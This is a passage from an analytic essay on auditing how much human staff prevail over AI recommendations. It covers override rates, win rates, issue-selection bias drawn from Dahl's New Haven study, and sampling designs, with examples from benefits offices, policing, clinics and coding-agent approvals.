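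Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. The share that still had a red signal at the end of the visit fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the shadow group, these shares stayed at 45–50% and about 40%.

The identity can be applied roughly to these numbers by treating visits that started red as disagreements and visits left red as those where the clinician's position stood. The human win rate then fell from about 83% (37.5 divided by 45) to about 57% (20 divided by 35). The override rate nearly halved because disagreements became about 22% less common and clinicians won them about 31% less often. The estimate is crude, since a visit can turn red later and some alerts concern omissions, but it shows that both factors fell, whereas a log of overrides alone would have shown only the total fall.

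Red signals became rarer among clinicians with the tool but not in the shadow group, so Korom and colleagues infer that the first group learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. Disagreement can therefore fall because people adopt the system's standards in advance, even if the system stays the same. Clinicians' win rate fell after Penda's managers started trying to lower it. They coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and sent each clinician their rate of visits left red and their rank among their peers. An institution can have good reasons for wanting its staff to lose more of these disagreements. Here patients may have benefited, as clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

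### Approvals of coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents produce a lot of override data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, an override rate of 3%, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

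The product is the same in both cases, so a general readiness to defer to Claude can't easily explain a thirteenfold difference. Programmers often have a view on how to approach a task, but seldom on a command that lists the files in a folder. Disagreement is therefore probably more common over plans, though people may also be more willing to insist on their view about a plan. Pooling the two would hide the higher rejection rate for plans. At these rates, a session with one plan and 50 permission prompts would have a combined override rate of 3.7%.

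Anthropic thinks the 97% figure suggests many users approve by reflex. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the 97% alone is no better evidence of reflexive approval than the 95% in Spain is for the claim about police officers.

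The company also ran an experiment that avoids this difficulty. While 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which 910 of them approved. Almost any programmer who read the command properly would have objected, so the share of latent disagreements on that prompt should be close to 100%, and the 13.6% who refused give a rough human win rate. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because the danger was equally plain throughout, the decline is good evidence that the testers' attention waned. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than they would have at work.

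The 97% covers only the commands that reached a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, and published these figures to support the change. Future approval rates will cover a different set of commands, so comparing them with the 97% would show little about whether programmers have become more careful.

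### Why the rates differ

Staff override an accurate system less often mainly because those who know their work seldom disagree with it. But a low override rate does not prove that a system is accurate, because people and software can miss the same things. RisCanvi's accuracy is disputed. Martínez Cristóbal cites a 2024 audit in which the tool's full assessment failed to flag 72% of prisoners at risk of violent reoffending. The Catalan justice department, as quoted in Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, says an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found "a robust predictive capacity". These are probably two interpretations of the same audit, and neither shows whether prison staff would have recognised the prisoners whom the tool missed.

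Too little time per case can lower both factors. A hurried caseworker may never form a view, and one who does may decide that acting on it would take too long. Eticas cites research from 2020 in which Spanish officers relied more on automatic scores when the pandemic increased their workload. The social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. In an office that introduces AI to save time, a healthy override rate may therefore fall even if the rules on overriding stay the same.

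Many institutions also ask people to explain a decision only when they disagree with the system. According to Martínez Cristóbal, Spanish officers must write an additional report if they disagree with VioGén, but not if they accept its assessment. Martínez Cristóbal adds that officials who contradict an algorithm are blamed alone if things go wrong, while the institution tends to treat an algorithm's error as a fault in the protocol. Martínez Cristóbal relies on laws, audits and other documents and does not measure how much officials fear blame, but a small calculation shows how strong the effect could be.

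Suppose a caseworker believes with probability p that their own answer is right and the system's is wrong. Overriding costs some extra effort, t, plus blame B if the caseworker turns out to be wrong. Accepting costs blame b if the system turns out to be wrong. A caseworker who wants to minimise the expected cost to themselves will override only when:

p > (B + t) / (B + b)

If both mistakes bring equal blame and overriding requires no paperwork, the threshold is 50%, and the caseworker follows the more likely answer. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, the threshold rises to 80%. If the paperwork is also half as burdensome as the blame for a mistaken acceptance, the threshold reaches 90%. Two offices with identical staff, files and software could therefore report very different override rates because one uses a longer form.

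Liability seems to explain low override rates better in prisons than in the police. An official who recommends release against a high RisCanvi score risks a scandal if the prisoner reoffends. A VioGén officer can only raise the risk level, and an unnecessary raise wastes police time but puts nobody in danger. Fear of blame should push officers towards overriding, so it does not explain the 5% override rate well. The additional report and the extra police work that a higher risk level creates are more plausible explanations. It is also possible that officers genuinely agree with the score.

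Too many alerts can raise the override rate. During testing at Penda, clinicians could get stuck in a loop where acknowledging one red alert made the tool check their unfinished notes and raise another. The designers fixed this and relaxed the tool's demands for a complete patient history, because clinicians may begin to ignore alerts that appear too often. According to Korom and colleagues, a visit might stay red because the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or chose not to act on it. Only in the last case can the clinician have weighed the advice.

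Inattention can raise or lower the override rate, depending on what happens by default. A clinician who ignores an alert keeps their own prescription, which counts as an override. A programmer who clicks through a prompt without reading it lets the agent go ahead, which counts as acceptance. In the benefits office, where refusals go out unless a caseworker objects within a day, an inattentive caseworker accepts everything. Equally inattentive people could therefore have an override rate near 80% in one institution and near 3% in another.

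### Counting participation instead

An institution could instead report how often people take part, rather than how often they override the AI. Suppose a software company announces that AI writes most of its code but that 88% of code changes still need a human to steer or contribute. That figure would be useful evidence about automation, since it would suggest that the company could not yet leave most of the work to AI alone.

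The share of changes that engineers contributed to would be a poor measure of who prevails. An engineer who rejects an agent's design and dictates another has contributed to the change, but so has one who supplies a missing file name and accepts everything else. The 12% of changes without an engineer's contribution don't count as AI wins either, because the engineers may have been happy with them. Dahl faced the same problem with the notables on New Haven's redevelopment committee, who took part in many decisions and apparently settled few of them.

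People can't override an individual change that they have no part in, so the override rate can't exceed the participation rate. With participation at 88%, this limit rules out few possible override rates. If participation fell to 10%, people could prevail over the AI position in at most one change in ten at that stage, although they might still influence the rest through the instructions they gave beforehand.

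### Using override trends

Institutions should still track override rates. The logs usually exist, the calculation takes minutes, and an office can repeat it every month without interrupting anyone. Boudreaux of RAND argues that the change in the rate over time matters most. A sudden fall in overrides is a good reason to find out what changed.

An override rate can fall because people disagree with the system less often or because they prevail in fewer of their disagreements. Suppose the benefits office's override rate drops from 10% to 5% in a year. If caseworkers disagreed with the system on 20% of files at the start and 10% at the end, the human win rate stayed at 50%, and the system probably came to match their judgment. If they still disagree on 20%, the win rate has halved to 25%. The office can tell which happened by asking caseworkers for independent judgments on a small random sample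 of files each year.

Suppose the office gets independent judgments on 200 files and finds 40 disagreements. It would then estimate that 20% of decisions involve a disagreement, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%. Dividing the 5% override rate by these figures gives a human win rate of 25%, with a range of about 19% to 33%. This range is still wide, but 200 files were enough to make it far narrower than the 5% to 100% range consistent with the log alone.

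Override rates are also informative when an office compares randomly chosen groups of files. It could require a written reason for every decision on half the files and keep the usual rule, which requires reasons only for overrides, on the other half. Random assignment should make disagreements about equally common in both halves, so any sizeable difference in override rates would come from the human win rate. If the override rate were 8% when every decision needed a reason and 4% under the usual rule, the usual rule would be cutting caseworkers' wins by about half. The office would learn this without knowing how many disagreements there were.

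When comparing override rates over time, the office should keep separate series for different kinds of decision, so that large numbers of trivial recommendations don't obscure the important ones. It should also mark every change to the software, the thresholds, the form or the default. It should avoid setting managers a target for the override rate, because they could raise the rate by having the system make more bad recommendations or lower it by lengthening the form.

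## How the choice of issues can settle the answer

An office can use independent judgments to calculate a human win rate, but the rate holds only for the kinds of decision the office examined. Programmers reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its permission prompts, so an auditor who studied only the plans would probably credit programmers with far more influence than one who studied only the prompts, even though both counted correctly. Dahl had the same problem in New Haven, where he had to pick three issue areas before knowing who won in them.

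### Dahl's reasons

Dahl had a sensible reason for choosing each area. Nominations determine who ends up in office. Public education was the largest item in the city budget, at between a quarter and a third of all spending, and most people deal with the schools at some point. Redevelopment involved a great deal of money and was likely to interest business leaders. The city bought and cleared land it regarded as slums, then resold it to developers, businesses and universities. Domhoff adds that newspapers and magazines were covering redevelopment heavily when Dahl was planning the study.

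Dahl studied these areas thoroughly. According to the magazine review *Democracy's Power Structure*, his research mainly tried to identify everyone involved in the decisions, using interviews and public records. But even a complete list of participants in three areas does not reliably show who takes part in a fourth.

Redevelopment in New Haven was also unusually large. Raymond Wolfinger, a political scientist who had watched the mayor and the mayor's aides at work, defended Dahl against the critics. His *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) cites a 1966 measure that put the city's renewal programme at $790 per resident, compared with an average of $54 for all cities. A researcher who studies a mayor's flagship programme when it is this large is quite likely to find that the mayor is powerful.

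### The case against the three areas

Domhoff's criticism is easiest to assess as a series of steps:

1. Dahl picked the areas for their visibility and apparent importance to the city as a whole, without asking business leaders or knowledgeable observers which issues mattered to them.
2. Both parties required their leaders to live in the city, and most notables lived in the suburbs.
3. Suburban notables had better schools nearby, and many of those in the city used private ones. Dahl acknowledged that their interest in the public schools was usually slight as a result.
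4. People rarely take part in decisions that the rules keep them out of or that they don't care about.
5. Notables would therefore have been scarce in nominations and education whether or not they ran the city.

This argument shows that two of Dahl's three areas could hardly have revealed a ruling elite in New Haven, even if one existed, so the absence of notables in those areas is weak evidence for either side.

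Domhoff also argues that nominations are not a policy issue, because there is no evidence that who got nominated made any difference. That seems too strong, since Domhoff's own account gives Mayor Lee and the mayor's staff a very important role in carrying out redevelopment, and a less capable mayor might have handled it differently.

A better objection concerns what Dahl left out. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argue in *Two Faces of Power* that the pluralists' approach and assumptions predetermine their conclusions. One of the paper's examples is the city's Board of Finance. Dahl wrote that the notables mainly wanted to prevent tax increases and that the board was one of their two most effective weapons. Yet he discussed tax rates only in general terms and did not examine the board's decisions or their effects on the schools.

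The board's powers make this a serious omission. The mayor appointed its members, who, according to Domhoff, came overwhelmingly from business. It recommended a tax rate that the elected aldermen could raise but not lower, and drew up departmental budgets that they could cut but not increase. It could therefore cap spending on schools before anyone argued about how to use the money. Dahl studied proposals to spend more on school libraries, but he did not study the board that set the spending limit.

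*Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, names other missing issues. Most of the important disputes that came to a head in the early 1960s concerned the treatment of Black residents, including busing and the integration of housing estates. Dahl can't be blamed for missing disputes that came to a head after his research ended, but the grievances behind them were probably older, and a study of decisions already on the city's agenda was unlikely to detect them.

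### What the pluralists answered

Wolfinger corrects the critics on two points. About a third of the notables lived in New Haven itself, and Economic Notables had qualified for Dahl's list by controlling property in the city, which gave them a stake in its politics wherever they lived.

The residence figure weakens the second step of the argument but doesn't eliminate it, since two-thirds of the notables still couldn't lead a party. The point about property supports the critics at least as much as it supports Dahl. A factory owner living in the suburbs had good reason to care about New Haven's property tax but very little reason to care about eye tests for schoolchildren or the promotion of teachers, both of which Dahl studied.

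The pluralists also replied more generally that important public issues are the fair test of a ruling elite. A group that rules a city must get its way on the things that matter most there. If believers in such an elite could answer every defeat by pointing to an issue that nobody had examined, the theory would again be impossible to refute. Wolfinger mentions a study of Seattle that used the reputational method and identified a power structure of big businessmen. The most important issue decided there during the research was a proposed "right-to-work" law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership. Most of the supposed leaders favoured it but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure lost. Even many victories on minor issues, such as street lighting, would not show that these men ruled Seattle.

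I think this reply succeeds against the claim that Dahl set out to refute.

A single clear defeat refutes the claim that one elite decides every important matter, but the elite must have wanted something and failed to get it. Seattle's businessmen were defeated in this sense, while notables who stayed out of a decision about eye tests were not. Dahl's own 1958 test called for key decisions on which the supposed elite wanted something different from everyone else. Decisions about education and nominations mostly fail that condition. Redevelopment comes closer, since even Domhoff agrees that every theory of urban politics predicts intense activity by businessmen there.

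Dahl's three areas therefore provide some evidence, nearly all of it from redevelopment, against the claim that an elite ran everything. They can't support an estimate of how much influence the notables had across all the city's decisions. A decisional audit needs such an estimate because a human win rate is a share, and one well-chosen case can't establish a share even though it can refute a universal claim.

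### How large the error can be

Suppose caseworkers and the AI system in the benefits office have 1,000 disagreements in a year, and 20 of them reach the newspapers. Managers watch those cases closely, and the caseworkers win 18 of them, or 90%. They win 294 of the other 980, or 30%. An auditor who worked from press reports would conclude that caseworkers win 90% of disagreements, when they actually win 31.2%.

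The size of the issue selection bias follows from three numbers:

error = (1 − s) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here, s is the share of all disagreements that belong to the group the auditor examined, r₁ is the human win rate in that group, and r₂ is the human win rate among the rest. In the example, the error is 0.98 × 0.6, or 58.8 percentage points.

The error does not depend on how many cases the auditor collects, so ten more years of press reports would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. The error disappears if reported and unreported cases have the same win rate, but the auditor can't find that out without examining some unreported cases.

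### Wider samples

Political scientists responded to the quarrel over New Haven partly by changing how they chose issues. In *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, Schumaker (1991) deliberately included routine matters and "nonissues" alongside the big controversies of Lawrence, Kansas. The 29 issues, which arose between 1977 and 1987, included seven on public services and welfare, six on economic development and five on the downtown. The rest dealt with neighbourhoods, personal liberties and the city's own institutions.

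Schumaker concluded that economic elites had less power than elected representatives and citizens, so a wider sample does not necessarily overturn a pluralist result. When social groups conflicted, however, the more advantaged side usually won. Schumaker thought these inequalities had arguably legitimate explanations, but some reviewers considered this view too favorable to the existing arrangements.

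Even this sample depended on Schumaker's judgment. Cities keep no complete list of their issues, and the lists that exist leave out nonissues by definition, so there was no full set of issues to sample at random.

Legislatures are easier to sample because they record the proposals that come before them. Researchers have still sampled them in very different ways. Robert Thomson, who studies decision-making in the European Union, included proposals only if their media coverage passed a threshold. Anyone can check how such a rule was applied, but it leaves out proposals that received little coverage.

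The INTEREURO project, which studied lobbying in the EU, tried to limit this problem. Beyer, Dür and colleagues (*Policy-centred sampling in interest group research*, 2014) wanted a sample that represented all issues and also the varying levels of conflict and mobilisation. These aims are hard to combine because a sample that mirrors the whole population may contain very few conflicts. The project drew 125 proposals, stratified by media coverage, and added 19 low-coverage cases at random. Those 19 allow only a rough check on low-coverage proposals. If half of them shared some feature, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way.

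Frank Baumgartner and colleagues sampled lobbyists in Washington and studied the issues they were working on. This method can pick up issues that no newspaper covered, but it misses issues on which nobody lobbies. The lobbyists' issues also did not resemble the public's priorities, so a study that started from voters' concerns would have examined quite different issues.

Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* took the most direct approach by drawing 60 policy proposals at random from the 1989–1990 Congress. It was the first study of a random sample of policy proposals. Burstein credits the idea to William Gamson's 1975 study of a sample of protest groups, and admits taking 25 years to see its use.

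Each of these designs has a rough equivalent in the benefits office.

| How the researchers found issues | Equivalent in the benefits office | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl: areas that seemed important | The three AI systems that managers discuss most | Systems that nobody discusses |
| Schumaker: a deliberate mix, including routine issues | A hand-picked mix of disputed and ordinary claims | Kinds of claim that did not occur to the auditor |
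| Thomson: coverage above a threshold | Claims that led to press reports | Disputes that stayed inside the office |
| Beyer and colleagues: groups defined by coverage | Separate draws of publicised and quiet claims | Detail about quiet claims, if that draw is small |
| Baumgartner and colleagues: issues reached through lobbyists | Claims that a sample of caseworkers and advisers are handling | Automatic refusals that nobody handles |
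| Burstein: a random draw of proposals | A random draw from the claims register | Rare but serious claims |

### What changed when the sample changed

Burstein found that people could get their way in Congress, but mostly on the few issues they noticed. Organised interests did not simply win the rest, because most issues drew too little political activity to matter much. Burstein also argued that estimates of public opinion's impact on policy are too high. Studies that start from opinion polls are prone to this error because pollsters tend to ask about issues that people have noticed, and politicians have most reason to listen on those issues.

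In *Democracy's Denominator*, Barabas (2016) started with hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, whether or not they were prominent. Public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did, and on highly salient issues that attracted media attention, the relationship was negative. Barabas then revisited published work and confirmed that the pattern depends on whether researchers start with survey questions and look for policies or start with the legislative agenda and look for surveys.

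Both studies suggest that samples built from polls can mislead, but they disagree about prominent issues. In Burstein's study the public got its way most often on prominent issues, while in Barabas's it did so least often on them. The studies cover different periods and select issues differently, which may explain the conflict. This conflict means that an auditor cannot apply a standard correction for publicity, such as subtracting twenty points from the win rate in publicised cases, because the adjustment might need to go the other way.

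### Keeping only the disagreements

The audit itself selects decisions by excluding those on which the person and the system agree. Calculating a human win rate requires this exclusion, but research on American inequality shows how a similar step can go wrong.

The political scientist Martin Gilens compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policies with the views of richer and poorer Americans. The groups usually agreed, so Gilens kept only the policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. In those cases, government seemed fairly responsive to the well-off and almost unresponsive to everyone else.

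Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Policies that the rich liked more than the poor did were, on average, more likely to be adopted than policies the rich liked less. The policies with the most support among the poor came disproportionately from the second group. Combining the groups could therefore make poor people's support seem to make no difference, even if policies with more of that support were more likely to be adopted within each group. Enns does not conclude that rich and poor have equal influence, because Gilens's data can't establish that either.

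A win rate is simpler but has a related weakness. Suppose a tight budget leads the benefits office to grant 30% of disputed claims, regardless of who wants to grant them. In 80 of 100 disagreements, the caseworker wants to grant the claim and the system recommends refusal. In the other 20, the positions are reversed. Caseworkers then win 24 of the 80 and 14 of the 20, for a human win rate of 38%. The system appears to prevail, although neither side's position affects the outcome. With 50 disagreements in each direction, the same office would have a human win rate of 50%.

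The auditor can detect this by reporting the two directions of disagreement separately. If the office grants 30% of claims both when only the caseworker wants to and when only the system recommends it, it isn't favouring either. A separate file of claims on which the two agree is also useful. If the office refuses many claims that both would have granted, something else is determining the outcome.

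### Famous disputes and convenient systems

An audit of AI could easily repeat Dahl's error by starting with well-known disputes. The 98 killings in the Spanish review of VioGén scores are an extreme example, because a case entered the review only after a woman had died. Such a review is valuable for finding dangerous mistakes, but it leaves out every case in which an officer raised a score and nobody was killed, so it can't show how often officers disagree with the software.

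Less extreme samples have the same problem because disputes often become famous for reasons connected with who won. A newspaper is more likely to report an eviction after an automatic refusal than a caseworker's correction of one, so a sample drawn from news reports would make people look weaker than they are. But publicity may also prompt a manager to reverse the refusal, which would make people look stronger.

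Letting a vendor choose which systems are audited creates a different bias, even if the vendor doesn't intend it. Suppose one company supplies the benefits office with tools for drafting letters, sorting claims and issuing refusals, and offers an auditor the records of the letter tool because they are complete and contain little personal data. Caseworkers rewrite its letters freely and win 95% of their disagreements with it. That figure could be accurate and still be useless for finding out who decides whether people get housing support. Like the public schools in New Haven, the letters would be an area where one side succeeds easily because little depends on it.

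The rule that party leaders had to live in the city also has a counterpart in these audits. An auditor might examine only decisions that a staff member formally signs, perhaps because those are the best documented. The sample would then exclude refusals sent automatically, and the audit would miss much of the system's influence.

### Three safeguards, tried on New Haven

Random selection, rules fixed in advance and a separate list of issues from critics could each reduce this bias. No one seems to have published a test of them in an audit of AI decisions, but we can work out roughly what each would have changed in Dahl's study.

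If Dahl had drawn decisions at random from the minutes of the city's boards, the sample would have included a proportionate number from the Board of Finance, and the worst omission would have been much smaller. Grievances that nobody had brought before a board would still have been missing. Burstein's experience with Congress suggests that the sample would also have contained a lot of tedious business.

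If 2% of disagreements in the benefits office concern evictions, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, too few to support any conclusion about evictions. The auditor can instead draw 100 eviction cases and 100 others. Suppose caseworkers win 40% of the first group and 80% of the second. The simple average is 60%, but evictions are only 2% of disagreements, so the overall human win rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 80%, or 79.2%. This calculation corrects only for the uneven sampling. The stakes weight separately accounts for whether an eviction should count for more than a late fee.

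Rules fixed in advance would have helped much less in New Haven. A rule to study the choice of candidates, the largest item in the budget and the biggest building programme would have led Dahl to the same three areas. Fixing the rules in advance prevents an auditor from dropping awkward cases after seeing who won, but it doesn't ensure that the issues were well chosen. Thomson's threshold, for example, is a clear rule that still favours visible issues.

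The rules also have to be precise. Wolfinger notes that Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, listed explicit criteria for choosing issues and that another political scientist, Andrew McFarland, suggested four more. Neither gave thresholds for separating important issues from unimportant ones, so two honest researchers could apply the criteria and choose different issues. An auditor would do better to use a rule such as "every housing refusal issued in March and October" and then sample randomly from those refusals.

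Critics would probably have improved Dahl's list the most. Opponents of the business leaders could have named the Board of Finance, and Black residents could have named housing and schools. Domhoff points out that Hunter and others had already asked local people which issues mattered.

But critics may nominate the cases that best support their own view, and they have blind spots. Wolfinger notes that Bachrach and Baratz's later book on Baltimore has an appendix on the key actors in the city's anti-poverty politics that omits, without explanation, unions, political machines, civil rights groups and neighbourhood organisations. A list from critics is therefore a poor substitute for a random sample, and mixing the two would bias the sample's estimate.

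The benefits office could ask tenants' advisers, claimants' lawyers and the staff union to nominate kinds of decision before any results are available. The auditor would draw cases at random within each kind, so that nobody could supply only the worst examples, and report the results separately from those of the main sample. If caseworkers win 70% of disagreements in the main sample but 30% in the nominated kinds, the auditor knows where to look more closely. The nominations can also expose gaps in the office's records. If six of the twenty kinds of decision the advisers name never appear in the claims register, a random draw from the register could not have included them.

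## Building a sampling frame of decisions made with AI

A claims register that omits whole kinds of decision is a faulty sampling frame, and drawing more cases from it won't fix that. *Coverage and frames*, Statistics Canada's guide for survey designers, defines the target population as the set of units somebody wants information about. It defines coverage error as the difference between statistics for that population and statistics for the units on the frame, or list.

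In the benefits office, the unit is one decision, and the target population might be every decision in a year that involved an AI system. This should include decisions where a caseworker read the system's recommendation, and those where the system issued a refusal by itself, moved the claim to the back of the queue or drafted the letter. A frame has undercoverage if it lacks some of these decisions, such as a grant that a caseworker decided with help from a chatbot on their own phone. It has overcoverage if it contains entries that don't belong, such as test claims that the vendor ran through the live system. A claim that was closed and reopened may appear twice, which roughly doubles its chance of selection unless the auditor removes the duplicate.

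An auditor can calculate the largest error that undercoverage could cause. If the frame covers 90% of all disagreements and caseworkers win 60% of those, the true human win rate is between 54%, if they lost every missing disagreement, and 64%, if they won every one. If the frame covers only half of all disagreements, the range is 30% to 80%.

### Cases, rules and systems

An office makes decisions at three levels. A case decision settles one claim. A rule decision settles how the office treats many claims, for example by setting the fraud score above which it refuses them. A system decision settles which product the office uses, what data it uses and what it predicts.

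Individual cases are the easiest decisions to sample, but they may not have the most influence. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in some large agencies the officials who once used their discretion over individual clients had vanished, and that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. An auditor who sampled only cases in such an agency would be studying the level with the least discretion. Many caseworkers, doctors and police officers still decide individual cases, so an audit needs to sample both cases and system design decisions.

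The levels also call for different human principals. *The Tale of Two Automated States*, a work on administrative law, separates decisions that apply the law to individuals or groups from decisions about how best to use public resources, and notes that "discretion" means very different things in the two. The person who sets the rules usually holds a different job from the caseworker and has a wider range of choices.

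Suppose the office handles 100,000 claims a year. The manager wants the system to refuse claims that score above 0.7 for fraud risk, the vendor's calibration tool recommends 0.6, and the office adopts 0.6. It then refuses 8,000 claims that score between the two. If the auditor lists the threshold decision alongside the claims and draws 4,000 entries, there is a 4% chance that the sample will include the threshold decision, and if it does, that decision will count as only one entry among 4,000.

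The sample may not adequately capture the decision about the threshold, even though it will include about 320 of the 8,000 refusals. Caseworkers may never have looked at those claims. If they did look and objected to all of them, the auditor would have 320 disagreements from a single dispute. If the manager had won the argument over the threshold, all 320 would have gone the other way.

The threshold therefore has to be a separate unit, with the manager as human principal and 0.6 as the AI position. An office may make only about thirty such decisions a year, few enough for the auditor to examine them all. The auditor should also record how many claims each rule affects, and report results for rules separately from results for claims. "Caseworkers won 70% of disagreements over claims, and managers won four of eleven over rules" is more informative than any average of the two, which would also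 require weighting the decisions by their stakes.

Decisions about the system itself, such as whether to buy it, often involve no AI position, though an AI assistant that ranks the bids for a contract would supply one. The auditor should list these decisions anyway and note who made them, because the case files won't show whether a vendor chose the data and the prediction target.

### Why logged overrides make a bad sample

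A log of overrides is convenient to sample because each entry contains two conflicting positions, but it includes only the disagreements that caseworkers won. If caseworkers disagree with the system 100 times and win 50, the log contains the 50 wins and none of the losses, so a sample of any size will give a human win rate of 100%. Appeals are probably biased the other way, because claimants appeal against refusals that stood and have no reason to appeal when a caseworker overturned one.

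The alternative is to start from all decisions, before anybody knows which of them are disagreements.

1. List every decision that the AI touched in the period, and remove duplicates and test entries.
2. Divide the list into strata by level, system, kind of decision and whether a person reviewed the outcome. Publicity and stakes can also define strata.
3. Draw decisions at random within each stratum, giving every decision on the list some chance of selection.
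4. Elicit the human position and the AI position independently.
5. Keep the disagreements, and note how many other decisions there were.
6. Record the selection probability of every decision drawn, including those on which nobody gave an answer.

The last step lets the auditor correct for uneven sampling, because a decision with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. For example, an office's log might contain 5,000 overrides and 95,000 accepted recommendations. The auditor draws 500 of the overrides (one in ten) and 3,800 of the acceptances (one in 25). The auditor finds that 450 of the sampled overrides were real disagreements, while the other 50 followed new evidence. In 200 of the sampled acceptances, the caseworker would have decided differently.

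A plain count gives the caseworkers 450 wins out of 650, or 69%. After weighting for selection probability, the sample represents 4,500 wins and 5,000 losses, a human win rate of 47%. The override log is inadequate only when it is the whole frame. Here it was one stratum, and it saved the auditor from searching for wins among thousands of routine approvals.

Some officials won't answer the auditor, and they may well be the ones too busy to contest the system's output. *Double sampling*, a paper on survey methods, describes a standard remedy, which is to draw a subsample of the people who didn't respond. The auditor could pick a random one in five of the unanswered files, pursue those until somebody decides them, and count each one five times.

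### How many decisions to draw

If the auditor draws disagreements independently, the 95% margin of error for a human win rate is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of disagreements. The margin is widest when p is 50%. If people and the system disagree on 10% of decisions, 4,000 draws yield about 400 disagreements, and the margin is at worst 4.9 percentage points. If they disagree on only 2%, the same 4,000 draws yield about 80 disagreements and a margin of 11 points, and the auditor would need 20,000 draws to get back to 400. A pilot of a few hundred files is worth the trouble because it shows roughly which situation the office is in.

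These figures are too optimistic if the disagreements come in clusters. An auditor of a national agency may find it easier to choose 20 caseworkers at random and draw 200 files from each than to draw files from everywhere. That still makes 4,000 draws and about 400 disagreements, 20 per caseworker. But some caseworkers insist on their view and others seldom do, so the twentieth disagreement from the same person adds less information than the first. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

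design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of disagreements per caseworker and ρ is the within-group correlation. ρ is 0 if caseworkers don't differ in how often they prevail, and 1 if each of them always wins or always loses. With m at 20 and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 400 disagreements then give about as much precision as 138 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4.9 points to 8.3.

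Adding caseworkers improves precision much more than reading more files from the same ones. With 20 caseworkers and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample cannot exceed 200 (20 divided by 0.1), even if the auditor reads every file those caseworkers have handled. Drawing 40 files from each of 100 caseworkers takes the same 4,000 draws and yields about four disagreements per person. The design effect falls to 1.3, the effective sample rises to about 308, and the margin of error shrinks to 5.6 points.

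The 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot would have to check. Some correlation is very likely, given how differently junior and senior radiologists respond to the same wrong advice. If the agency has only 20 caseworkers and the auditor includes all of them, the penalty disappears for a result that describes only those people's decisions that year, but it still applies to predictions of what would happen with different staff.

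The same formula applies to the 320 refusals. One threshold decided all of them, so their correlation is 1, the design effect is 320, and the effective sample size is one.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Getting independent human judgments is the expensive part. At ten minutes a file, 4,000 files take 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. Two-phase sampling can reduce this expense. As *Optimal linear estimation in two-phase sampling* describes the method, researchers first draw a relatively large sample and collect inexpensive information about it. That sample then serves as the frame for a smaller one, in which they measure what they want to know.

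In the benefits office, officials could first spend two minutes per claim on a one-page summary that omits the AI output. Suppose their quick judgments conflict with the AI output on 700 of the 4,000 claims. Officials then read the full file for all 700, and for a random 660 of the 3,300 apparent agreements. They find 340 real disagreements in the first group and 12 in the second. Because they read one in five of the apparent agreements, each of the 12 counts as five, so the estimate for the whole sample is 340 + 60, or 400 disagreements.

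The two phases together take 360 hours, a little over half the original time, but the estimate is less precise. Because a few cases now carry five times the weight of the rest, the sample is about as precise as one of 250 independent disagreements. The worst-case margin of error is 6.2 points, which many auditors would accept.

Auditors should not skip the 660. Skipping them would save another 110 hours but miss 15% of the disagreements, and those are probably unusual because they depend on details a summary leaves out. No weight can represent claims that had no chance of selection. For a claim that could be selected in both phases, the auditor multiplies the two probabilities. If the 4,000 claims came from 100,000, each had a one-in-25 chance in the first phase, and a one-in-five chance in the second makes its overall chance one in 125.

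### Where the list can come from

No institution is likely to keep a single list of the decisions it makes with AI, so an auditor will have to assemble one from records made for other purposes.

| Source | What it can supply | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Individual outputs, with times and software versions | Use of other tools, such as private chatbots; anything past its deletion date |
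| Case files | Outcomes, and sometimes the official's reasons | The AI's part in a decision, if nobody wrote it down |
| Procurement registers | Systems the institution bought, and from whom | Free tools, software that staff built, and AI features that vendors add to existing products |
| Meeting minutes | Formal choices of rules and thresholds | Settings that a technician or vendor changed without a meeting |
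| Public AI inventories | Systems that the institution declared | Undeclared systems, and all individual decisions |

Logs and case files suit sampling at the level of cases, minutes suit rules, and registers and inventories suit systems. Registers and inventories can't supply a sample of claims, but an auditor can use them to find gaps in the sampling frame. If the procurement register lists a tool for sorting claims and the auditor has no logs from any such tool, there is a gap to fill before drawing a sample.

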